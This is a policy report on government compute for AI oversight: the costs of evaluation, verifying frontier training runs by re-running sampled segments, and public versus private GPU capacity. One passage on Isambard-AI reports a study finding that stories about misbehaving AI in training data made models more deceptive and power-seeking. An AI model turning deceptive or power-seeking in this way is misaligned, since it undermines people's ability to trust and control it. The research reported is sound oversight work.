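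Token prices would have to fall just as fast to keep the bill from rising. GPU rental prices rose in 2026, so most of the saving would have to come from more efficient models and software. The drop from $429 to $168 between two closely related models suggests such savings can come quickly, but it is only one case.

Evaluators can sometimes use fewer tokens. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. But new models also solved new tasks that were hard to predict from small runs, and governments most need to know about those tasks. For agent tests, Hugging Face reports that choosing tasks of medium difficulty cuts costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

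Tests made of week-long tasks would raise the estimate most. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on one such task in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing software. At a billion tokens per attempt, a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would use a trillion tokens, ten times the worked example. Running them on the illustrative model would take about 280,000 GPU-hours, or 45 days on 256 GPUs.

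More GPUs would shorten this only up to a point. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, one attempt of a billion tokens would take about nine days, however many GPUs the government had. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13, and that OpenAI released the model in mid-November. Evaluators couldn't finish a test of week-long tasks in four days, so labs would have to give them earlier access. With two weeks, evaluators would need about 830 GPUs to finish all thousand attempts, more than the CAISI+ memo proposed.

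### What a small budget covers

The estimates below use October's price of $2.74 per H100-hour. Each covers one evaluation or experiment and leaves out the cost of staff, secure buildings and work that evaluators have to redo.

| Task | Access | Rough compute | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | API | 6–700 GPU-hours | Up to $2,000 |
| Agent tests at current budgets | API, ideally without safeguards | 240–28,000 GPU-hours | $700–76,000 |
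| Agent tests of week-long tasks | The same, for several weeks | 280,000 GPU-hours | $760,000 |
| Hosting a large model for two weeks | Weights | About 24 GPUs | $22,000 |
| Retraining a large model for one week | Weights or a training interface | About 200 GPUs | $92,000 |
| Training 50 small models | The government's own data and models | 200,000 GPU-hours | $560,000 |
| Training 50 models ten times larger | The same | 20 million GPU-hours | $56 million |
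| Repeating a run of 10^27 FLOP | All the lab's data, code and settings | 700 million GPU-hours | $1.9 billion |

The equipped CAISI's $5.7 million would cover question sets, current agent tests, hosting and some further training for every major model in a year, and could also pay for a few experiments on small models. Today's CAISI could spend $680,000, which would cover the basic tests of several models, but a single experiment with 50 small models would use most of it. Neither centre would need a large permanent cluster for this work, but each would need a few hundred GPUs at short notice when a lab offered early access.

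A few tasks would justify hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Evaluators may soon need that many to test agents on week-long jobs before a model's release. Safety researchers already need thousands to find out whether results from small models apply to larger ones. This research doesn't have to happen just before a release, so it could use a shared public supercomputer instead of one reserved for the regulator.

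No regulator could afford to repeat the largest training runs. One run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about 23 times the equipped CAISI's annual budget, and the regulator would have to pay again for each new model it checked.

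## Checking a training run by re-running parts of it

A regulator that can't repeat a whole frontier training run might still be able to re-run a small random sample of it. Most other monitoring relies on records, inspections or tests of the finished model. With this method, the regulator does the checking on its own GPUs, so the number it has directly affects how much it can check.

Re-running parts of a training run would help a government check whether a lab trained a model as it reported. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement relies on developers' own reports. A lab might also promise to leave dangerous biological data out of training. Re-running would help confirm that the finished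 model was trained on a particular dataset, which inspectors could then search for such data.

### How a check works

Jia and colleagues proposed an early version in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning". *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that Mauricio Baker wrote with Lennart Heim, Miles Brundage and two others, describes how an overseer could use the method. A check has four steps:

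1. Before training starts, the lab sends the overseer hashes of its data, its code and the model's starting weights. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. It doesn't reveal the contents, but changing even one character of the file produces a different hash.
2. During training, the lab regularly saves the state of the model and sends a hash of each saved state. The training between two neighbouring saved states is one segment.
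3. The overseer picks segments at random. For each one, the lab loads the saved state and the data onto a secure cluster, which checks the files against the hashes.
4. The cluster repeats the training in that segment and compares its result with the lab's next saved state.

The lab has to send its hashes before it knows which segments the overseer will pick. If it later corrects a false record, the record will no longer match its hash. The lab also can't wait until the run is over to hash its records, because the overseer would then have no evidence of when the lab made them.

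### How many segments to check

If a fraction p of a run's segments are false, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the amount of computing under review, so 300 are enough whether the lab cuts its run into 10,000 segments or a million.

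Longer segments take more compute to check. Suppose the overseer has 512 GPUs, the top of the CAISI+ memo's range, and each does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, for a total of about 2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. If the lab cuts a run of 10^27 FLOP into 10,000 segments, each segment has 10^23 FLOP, so 300 checks take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 4.6 years on the cluster. If the lab cuts the same run into a million segments, 300 checks take about 17 days.

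| Segments in the run | FLOP in each | Time for 300 checks on 512 GPUs | Cost at October's H100 price | Storage for the weights in every saved state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^23 | 4.6 years | $57 million | 8,100 terabytes |
| 100,000 | 10^22 | 5.6 months | $5.7 million | 81,000 terabytes |
| 1 million | 10^21 | 17 days | $570,000 | 810,000 terabytes |

The size of the pieces therefore determines the size of the cluster. The overseer would need about 51,000 GPUs to finish the checks in the first row within 17 days. The checks in the middle row would use up a year of the equipped CAISI's compute budget. A rule on how often labs must save and hash their models could reduce a regulator's costs more than any discount on GPUs, but it has to be in force before the run begins.

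A segment can't usefully be shorter than one training step, in which the model processes one batch of data and the computer adjusts the weights once. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a frontier run takes millions of steps, so if it were split into a million segments, each would have a few steps.

Shorter segments also shift costs to the lab, which must store more sets of weights. The storage column uses the same paper's figure of about 810 gigabytes for the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model. Baker and colleagues price ordinary solid-state drives at about $45 a terabyte, so keeping a million sets of weights would cost around $36 million. Restarting training from a saved state also requires the running averages of past corrections, and storing those too would multiply the cost several times.

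A lab could instead hash all million states and keep only 10,000 of them. When the overseer asked for a missing state, the lab would regenerate it from the last one kept before it, and the hash would confirm that the two matched. On average, the lab would repeat half the gap between two kept states. Three hundred requests would take about 1.5% of the original run's compute, or nearly $29 million of GPU time. The overseer would still pay only $570,000.

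Three hundred clean checks could still miss false records in about 1% of the run. For a 10^27 FLOP run, that is 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model at the EU's threshold. To have a 95% chance of catching false records in 0.1% of segments, the overseer would need 3,000 checks. Even if the run were divided into a million segments, those checks would take 512 GPUs about 170 days.

Cankaya argues that an overseer can rely partly on deterrence, since a lab that wants to stay hidden fails if it is caught once. A lab expects to lose by cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If 0.1% of segments are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, so the penalty would have to be about four times the lab's gain. Raising the penalty takes legislation, which may cost less than ten times as much GPU time.

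Checking inference this way would use much less compute. For the illustrative trillion-parameter model, re-running 300 answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about eight GPU-hours. This could show whether the lab was giving customers the model it had submitted for testing. The lab would have to store customers' prompts, some of which are private. Baker and colleagues suggest storing them for only a few days, or storing only a sample that the overseer picks from their hashes.

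### Why the same calculation gives different answers

The overseer's result often won't match the lab's exactly, though in principle it should. Computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

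A GPU splits long sums among many small processors and may add the parts in whatever order they finish, so the same sum can come out slightly different when it is repeated. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so these small differences can grow. An overseer who re-runs part of the training and finds a mismatch can't immediately tell whether the lab lied or the chips added the numbers in a different order.

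The simplest solution is to accept results that are close enough. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. But a false record that stayed within the tolerance would pass.

The lab could also force its GPUs to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. Fixing the order is harder with very large models because labs often split single layers across several GPUs. Existing fixed-order settings then cut the speed of the connections between GPUs by 64% to 89%, and the paper proposes new software to avoid this.

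If the lower range held at frontier scale, a fixed order would add between $30 million and $156 million to a $1.9 billion run. That is at least 50 times what the overseer would spend on re-running 300 short segments. Labs would probably object more to this cost than to the checks. Still, exact repetition is possible on some large systems. According to Baker and colleagues, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on "fully deterministic" infrastructure, which used Google's own chips.

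Under Cankaya's proposal, the lab would run at close to full speed and record everything that affects the order of the sums, including the chip type, the software versions, the number of inputs processed together, and how the lab divided the work between GPUs. The overseer could then reproduce the order in software, even on different chips. Cankaya has demonstrated this for inference on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a program not yet optimised for speed. The times in the table assume that the overseer's GPUs work at normal training speed. If reproducing the order made them ten times slower, 17 days would become almost six months.

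### Protecting the lab's data

To repeat a segment, the overseer's machines need the lab's weights, code and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that each side secures against the other. The overseer supplies and runs the machines, so it knows that nobody has rigged the calculation. The lab's representatives supervise the work and control what information leaves the room, so the overseer learns little more than whether the segment passed. A secure evaluation cluster would already have much of this protection.

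Nobody can fully inspect a modern GPU for hidden functions, so Cankaya would divide the check between two kinds of machine. A fast, untrusted GPU would repeat the calculation without receiving the lab's claimed result, so a compromised chip couldn't copy the answer. A much simpler device, which the overseer can trust, would compare its result with the lab's.

Cankaya would put all of this inside the lab's own data centre so that the lab's secrets never leave, even in encrypted form. Three separate sets of machines, one trusted by the lab, one by the overseer and one by a third party, would have to agree before any result went out. The setup might fit into three server racks, which would suit samples of inference better than long stretches of training. It would also need three times as many GPUs as a single cluster, because each set repeats the same work.

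Researchers designed most of these precautions for treaties between rival states such as the United States and China. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". They add that many of the methods also apply to domestic regulation, and that physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. A domestic regulator could send inspectors into a company's building and prosecute anyone who tampered with the equipment, so it could probably manage with one cluster and ordinary chips.

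### What a match does not prove

If the overseer gets the same result as the lab, the lab's record is consistent, but this doesn't prove that the lab carried out the recorded training. Baker and colleagues therefore want further checks, such as confirming that the lab chose its starting weights and the order of its data at random, and that the model improved at the expected rate. They say it is unclear which combination of checks would be enough, and that researchers have tested these methods only in a few experiments.

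Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, makes this kind of check harder. The model produces much of its own training data during training, so the lab can't commit to the data or its order in advance. Labs increasingly use reinforcement learning to give models their most advanced abilities, so a method that covered only the earlier stages of training would miss much of what regulators care about.

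A consistent record can also be incomplete, so the overseer needs a second check that the lab has declared all the computing its data centres did. An auditor can compare available GPU-hours with declared ones, but this is only a rough check because it is hard to know how much work a GPU did in each hour. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips run at below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the job. They suggest using power meters and other sensors, along with careful estimates of how fast each declared job should run.

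Errors in those estimates could easily matter more than errors in the sampling. If the overseer estimates that each GPU does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, it will expect a 10^27 FLOP run to take 694 million GPU-hours. If the GPUs actually achieve 5 × 10^14, the run will take only 556 million. The overseer would then miss 139 million GPU-hours, enough for another 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. That is 25 times the 1% that 300 checks are meant to catch, so buying more GPUs for more checks would help little until the estimates improved.

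Baker and colleagues suggest finding undeclared clusters by tracking chips from the factory, interviewing staff, protecting whistleblowers and using intelligence agencies. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. But labs may need fewer people as AI does more of the work. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined effort at secrecy. Perfecting the re-runs would gain little if hidden clusters were easy to build, because a cheating lab would look for the weakest check.

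### What exists so far

By mid-2026, researchers had demonstrated pieces of this system on small models, but the complete system had been described and not built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute. It estimated that they could do so after about five years of serious effort, including building a data centre that both sides had verified.

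Some researchers are now trying to collect evidence that doesn't come from the lab. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The overseer would receive only the hashes, while the lab kept the data and produced parts of it on request. A glass splitter in the optical cable would give the lab a copy of everything the overseer received, so the lab could confirm that no secrets had leaked.

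They published a specification, not a working device, and expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design is for data centres that serve customers, and would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building but wouldn't directly detect the work. Monitoring training more closely would mean recording the traffic between GPUs, which is far heavier and more expensive to capture. Cankaya fits the recorder into a complete system with a sealed room for re-running, but calls the plan a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

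Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute to test how well monitoring equipment withstands attacks. The equipment will be fitted to two servers with 16 H100s in total, and is supposed to show where the chips are, what they are used for and which model they have loaded. The institute will plan its own attacks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand, and the results will be public even if the equipment fails.

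This is a better test than a company's own demonstration, but it mostly tests monitoring equipment. Lucid Computing also intends to develop prototypes for re-running work. It cites a review by the engineering firm Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms but rated the security of re-running servers "not on track" and found that nobody had begun attacking such systems to look for weaknesses. Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use with an error of at most 10%. A 10% error on a 10^27 FLOP run would be 10^26 FLOP, the Biden administration's reporting threshold. Lucid also acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips.

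Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for a trusted cluster. They let someone prove mathematically that they did a calculation correctly without revealing anything else about it. In the design that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published in June 2026, the overseer would still choose which steps to check, but the lab would repeat them on its own GPUs and send back a proof of about 200 kilobytes. The overseer would need hardly any GPUs and would never handle the weights.

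Earlier proof systems were far too slow to check training runs. One took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens, and training is harder to prove than inference. The new design reduces the work by checking only random parts of each calculation. Its inventors estimate that it would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs would have to add numbers in a fixed order. It would still need a recorder on the network to provide independent evidence.

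They think a proof of concept could be ready in about three years, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that calculates weight adjustments. Nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters, and if it can't be done, they would have to redesign the system. The first version also wouldn't cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A government that wants to re-run parts of frontier training before the end of the decade should therefore plan on needing secure GPUs.

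## What governments own, what the labs own, and who uses the public machines

Governments already own far more GPUs than a testing body would need. Britain's largest AI supercomputer has more than 5,000, about ten times the top of the CAISI+ memo's range, and the US Energy Department has many more. Scientists, start-ups and nuclear weapons laboratories use most of them. Even the largest public machines are small next to what one frontier lab uses.

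### The labs' machines

Clusters contain different chips, so the research institute Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision kind common in AI, by the H100's. These are the speeds manufacturers advertise, so real performance can differ.

In late November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates it has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and that its computers can draw 1,246 megawatts (MW). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has about 818,000.

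These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in early November. If the extra 300 MW is new hardware, SpaceXAI added around 350,000 H100-equivalents within weeks, 65 times the capacity of Britain's biggest public AI machine. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

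Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on satellite images, building permits and company statements. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size makes little difference to a comparison with governments, where the gap is a factor of hundreds.

Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including chips, buildings and land. At that rate, a government would pay about $47 billion to match Colossus 2.

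Because a lab may use many sites and a site may serve several labs, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity used by each of five labs. OpenAI had the highest estimate at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, though Google DeepMind may have had more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies.

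About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, which a regulator doesn't need to match. The other half, for research and training, came to roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's total compute has probably grown a lot since then. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported forecasts implying that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their computing capacity during 2026, which would give OpenAI nearly 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

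### How much of the world's AI compute is public

The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of government and university clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for private clusters.

The remaining 20% is probably too high an estimate of the public sector's share. It comes from a database of known clusters, and a separate count of chip purchases suggests a lower figure. In that count, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. The other 29% includes every Chinese company, SpaceXAI, smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, and all other private buyers, as well as governments. For the public share to be 20%, governments and universities would have to own more than two-thirds of that 29%.

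Nobody has a precise figure, because the purchase data list a significant minority of chips as "Other". The private share has probably also risen since 2025. If both growth rates held for another year, it would rise from 80% to about 86%.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

AIRR consists mainly of two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million. It has 5,444 GPUs according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (June 2025), or 5,448 according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (July 2025) from DSIT, the department that AISI belongs to. Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Colossus 2 has about 270 times the capacity of Isambard-AI.

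In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 "AI exaFLOPS" to 420 by 2030. An exaFLOP here is 10^18 operations per second, but a chip's speed depends on which operations one counts. DSIT probably used Nvidia's highest advertised figure for the H100, since Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips come to 21.6 exaFLOPS at that rate. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic, which doubles its rated speed. The 2030 target would then be about 106,000 H100-equivalents.

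That would be a very large machine for a university, but only about 7% of what Colossus 2 has now. A twentyfold increase in five years means doubling every 14 months. The size of the largest private site has been doubling twice as fast. Spending is also not due to pass £300 million a year until 2029.

DSIT expects public machines to make up a small share of Britain's computing capacity and doesn't intend to catch up with the labs. It wants private companies to build most of the rest in "AI Growth Zones". It plans to expand AIRR with both purpose-built supercomputers and rented cloud capacity. Separately, the government has committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, for traditional scientific simulation as well as AI.

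### Who gets time on the British machines

If every GPU in Isambard-AI ran all year, the machine would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours. The government distributes them through several routes.

| Route | Who may apply | Main purpose | GPU-hours per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway (2025) | UK researchers and companies | First use of an AI supercomputer; testing code | Up to 10,000 over three months |
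| Rapid Access (2025) | Small and medium-sized UK companies | Early development of AI products | Up to 20,000 over three months |
| AI for Science (November 2025) | UK universities, research bodies, charities and companies | Materials, fusion, medicine, biology, quantum technology, automated discovery | 200,000 or 1 million |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers in any sector | Much the same science priorities | 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or 12 months |
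| Sovereign AI (2026) | UK AI start-ups | Building strategically important companies | Up to 1 million |
| AISI's own track | AISI | Testing models; safety and security research | Not specified |

The biggest of these awards, 1.4 million GPU-hours, equals 160 GPUs running for a year, or about 3% of the machine. Testing AI labs' claims is not a priority in any of the open routes. *AIRR compute opportunity*, from Britain's public research funder UKRI, lists six priorities. The closest is AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) has almost the same list. The June 2025 call added defence and national security, but only research groups at universities and public institutes could apply.

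Safety researchers do get time on public machines. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes how Geodesic Research trained language models from scratch on Isambard-AI to test whether stories about AI affect how a model behaves. The team mixed invented news, research articles and fiction into the training data. Stories about badly behaved AI made the models more deceptive and power-seeking, and stories about well-behaved AI had the opposite effect, even when they made up only 0.1% of the data. According to the university, OpenAI has since used Geodesic's datasets in its own experiments.

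This kind of work informs oversight, but it doesn't check a particular lab's claim about a particular model. The application process would also work badly for such checks. Applicants for open access review one another's proposals, and UKRI then uses a partial lottery to choose among the good ones. The AI for Science call stayed open for a month before its panel could choose anyone, while AISI had four days with the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

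Demand for the machine is growing fastest among start-ups. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million investment fund, has its own access track alongside AISI's. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names six start-ups that would receive computing time in the first round. If each got the maximum of 1 million GPU-hours, together they would use about 13% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity.

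Demand soon far exceeded that. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported more than 200 applications in three months for over 67 million GPU-hours, 1.4 times what the whole machine can supply in a year. The fund responded in June by doubling the compute available to its start-ups. One of Sovereign AI's focus areas is "trust & assurance", so a company that builds testing tools could qualify, but it would compete with companies working on drug discovery and new AI models.

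### What AISI's £1.5 billion consists of

AISI officially lists "priority access" to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the exascale supercomputing programme, which are shared national facilities. Press reports and supporters often say only that AISI has access to £1.5 billion of compute, but that sum is what the programmes cost and doesn't show how large AISI's share is.

Much of the hardware also doesn't exist yet. The government expects to have invested a little over £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030. AISI gives no breakdown of the £1.5 billion, but these two machines can account for less than a quarter of it. The rest presumably includes the Edinburgh supercomputer and later phases of AIRR.

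In 2023, UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* announced that the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, would have priority access to AIRR. The 2025 roadmap strengthened this to a guarantee of dedicated access and let AISI decide how to use its time without going through a scientific panel. But its chapter on allocation gives no number of GPUs or hours. The trade association techUK welcomed the new system and said that "more detail is needed".

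AISI's account of its resources doesn't include the GPU-hours it has used either. The University of Bristol says at least one AISI project, the study of poisoned training data, ran on Isambard-AI. The researchers trained their own models, so the project is evidence that AISI uses the machine for research, but not that it hosts labs' unreleased models there.

AISI also relies on commercial computing. Its Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended, offers up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to the UK government. The full amount would buy roughly 2 million GPU-hours at October's H100 price. Amazon's credits may have been easier to arrange, since researchers can use them from abroad and don't have to wait for a slot on a shared machine.

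AISI's priority could be valuable because UKRI and DSIT reserve the right to pause other users' access for a high-priority project or an urgent national need. A tenth of Isambard-AI is 545 GPUs, more than the CAISI+ memo proposed for its secure core. AISI could probably get that many quickly if ministers were willing to interrupt other work, such as cancer research, for a fortnight. Under the published terms, other users would get as much notice as possible, but it is unclear whether a routine pre-release test would count as urgent.

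### The United States

America's largest public supercomputers belong to the Energy Department. Frontier in Tennessee has about 38,000 GPUs, Aurora in Illinois about 64,000, and El Capitan in California about 44,000. Their AMD and Intel chips vary widely in how well they run AI, so adding up the GPUs overstates how much AI work the machines could do.

El Capitan exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so that the government can maintain them without test explosions. Frontier and Aurora are used for open science. Most of their time goes to researchers from universities, companies and government who win yearly competitions judged on scientific merit. The laboratories' directors allocate a smaller share at their discretion, so an evaluator could ask for time but would have no right to it.

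President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to combine the department's supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI-driven research. The order names manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors as starting priorities. A month earlier, the department had announced that it planned to work with Nvidia and Oracle on Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs. Solstice is also meant for science, and would have almost 20 times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI.

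NAIRR has been more open to safety work. The first call of its pilot, in 2024, invited research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and later calls covered other fields and teaching. But NAIRR serves American researchers and educators, not regulators. Nagar and Eaves estimated its supply at only about 5,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, though the United States has five times Britain's population.

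A country can have a lot of compute that is of little use to its testing body. CAISI rented cloud GPUs to host DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the US government owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Renting was probably quicker than moving the model to a supercomputer that has different chips and that scientists are already waiting to use.

California is planning its own public computing cluster, called CalCompute. SB 53, a state AI safety law enacted in September 2025, set up a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027. The law is meant to widen access to compute for research that benefits the public. It didn't provide any GPUs, and the consortium can do its work only if the legislature funds it.

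### Europe and Asia

The European Union is building on a bigger scale than Britain. The think tank interface counts 19 AI Factories, publicly supported computing centres with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each. If all 19 reached that maximum, they would have a total of 475,000, about a third of Colossus 2. Smaller companies, researchers and start-ups can use the centres to develop and test AI systems.

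In April 2025, the European Commission also proposed five "gigafactories" for training frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's report on a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin. Seven sites of the minimum size would have 700,000 H100-equivalents in total, a little under half of what Colossus 2 already has. The EU intends to run the sites as partnerships with private companies, so the public would own only part of that capacity.

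None of this automatically reaches the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office is not among the users that interface lists for the AI Factories. The Act does let the Commission evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do it. The EU has given its regulator a legal power that Britain and the United States have not given theirs, but its computing programmes mostly serve industrial policy.

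Asian programmes have similar aims. India's national AI mission offered about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025. Private data centres own them, and start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent them at a subsidised price. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, is open to companies and universities. In October 2025, South Korea and Nvidia announced a plan to bring more than 260,000 GPUs to the country, about 50,000 for government-led projects and most of the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai.

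Public and private compute are harder to tell apart in China. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese compute cover chips sold to Chinese companies and don't measure state ownership. China's big sites are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Public and private totals

The table gives H100-equivalents where estimates exist and GPU counts elsewhere. GPU counts are not directly comparable across GPU types. The ranges for the five labs are 90% confidence intervals.

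| Sector | Machine, lab or programme | Capacity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | AI chips sold worldwide | About 20 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 |
| Private | OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents (1.25–2.19 million) | December 2025 |
| Private | Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | December 2025 |
| Private | Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | December 2025 |
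| Private | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | December 2025 |
| Private | SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | December 2025 |
| Private | Colossus 2, the largest single site | 1.475 million | November 2026 |
| Public | Isambard-AI | About 5,400 H100-equivalents | 2025 |
| Public | Dawn | 1,024 Intel GPUs | 2025 |
| Public | AIRR's target | About 106,000 H100-equivalents | Planned for 2030 |
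| Public | Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan | About 146,000 AMD and Intel GPUs | 2025 |
| Mixed | NAIRR pilot | About 5,000 H100-equivalents | 2025 estimate |
| Public | EU AI Factories | Up to 475,000 H100-equivalents | Full planned size |
| Mixed | EU gigafactories | At least 700,000 H100-equivalents | Plan as of November 2026 |
| Mixed | India's subsidised GPUs | About 38,000 GPUs | Late 2025 |
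| Public | ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200 GPUs | 2025 |

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide by then, allowing for the few months it takes to install new chips. The labs therefore used a little under 40% of the total, while Isambard-AI made up about 0.03%.

### Why a large total can leave a regulator with nothing

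Davies and Vipra (2025), in a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, loosely define public compute as government funding that gives particular groups access to computing resources, whether as hardware or as vouchers for a private cloud. Under this definition, a programme can be generous and successful without giving any compute to regulators, who may not be among those groups.

Even a regulator with a share of a public machine may not be able to use it. A lab is unlikely to put unreleased weights on a machine that hundreds of outside researchers log in to, so the regulator might have a generous allocation and no model to run. Software written for Nvidia GPUs also often needs substantial work before it runs well on Dawn's Intel chips or Frontier's AMD ones, and an evaluator with a few days before a release doesn't have time to rewrite it. The regulator also needs its slot in time for the test,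 which may have to finish this week when the next opening is a month away.

The compute a regulator can use for oversight is the national total, multiplied by the share reserved for oversight, multiplied by the fraction of that share that is secure, compatible and available when a model arrives. Expanding AIRR twentyfold raises only the national total, so a regulator with no reserved share would still have no compute for oversight.

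Testing needs only a small share of the public machines, however. Five per cent of Isambard-AI would be about 270 GPUs, enough for most of the tests a regulator now runs, and 1% of AIRR's 2030 target would be about 1,060. A written guarantee of either would take little computing time from scientists. It would have to specify how many GPUs AISI gets, how much notice AISI must give, and whether another department can take them back. DSIT could publish these terms without revealing which models AISI is testing, as the government already does with the number of GPU-hours a start-up can have.

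## Whether independent testing requires state-owned machines

A few hundred reserved GPUs on a public supercomputer would cover most of what a government testing body does now. The body could also rent GPUs from a cloud company or query the model on the lab's machines. A tester that runs a model itself gains independence mostly from holding the weights, which it can also do on rented machines. Owning the machines matters for fewer tests, mainly those that combine a lab's secret weights with classified questions.

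The table compares four places to run a test. The last two columns assume that the government already has the weights.

| | Lab's public interface | Lab's own machines, with testers on site | Rented commercial cloud | Government hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the test questions | The lab | The lab, unless special hardware hides them | The government, and possibly the cloud company | The government |
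| Who picks the model version | The lab | The lab, though testers may be able to check its records | The government | The government |
| Who can cut off access | The lab or its home government | The lab or its home government | The cloud company or its home government | Another part of the same government |
| Whether classified questions are possible | No | Only with an approved site and cleared staff | Only in a cloud approved for secrets | Yes, in an approved building |
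| Who has to prevent theft of the weights | The lab, which makes no new copy | The lab, which makes no new copy | The cloud company and the government | The government |

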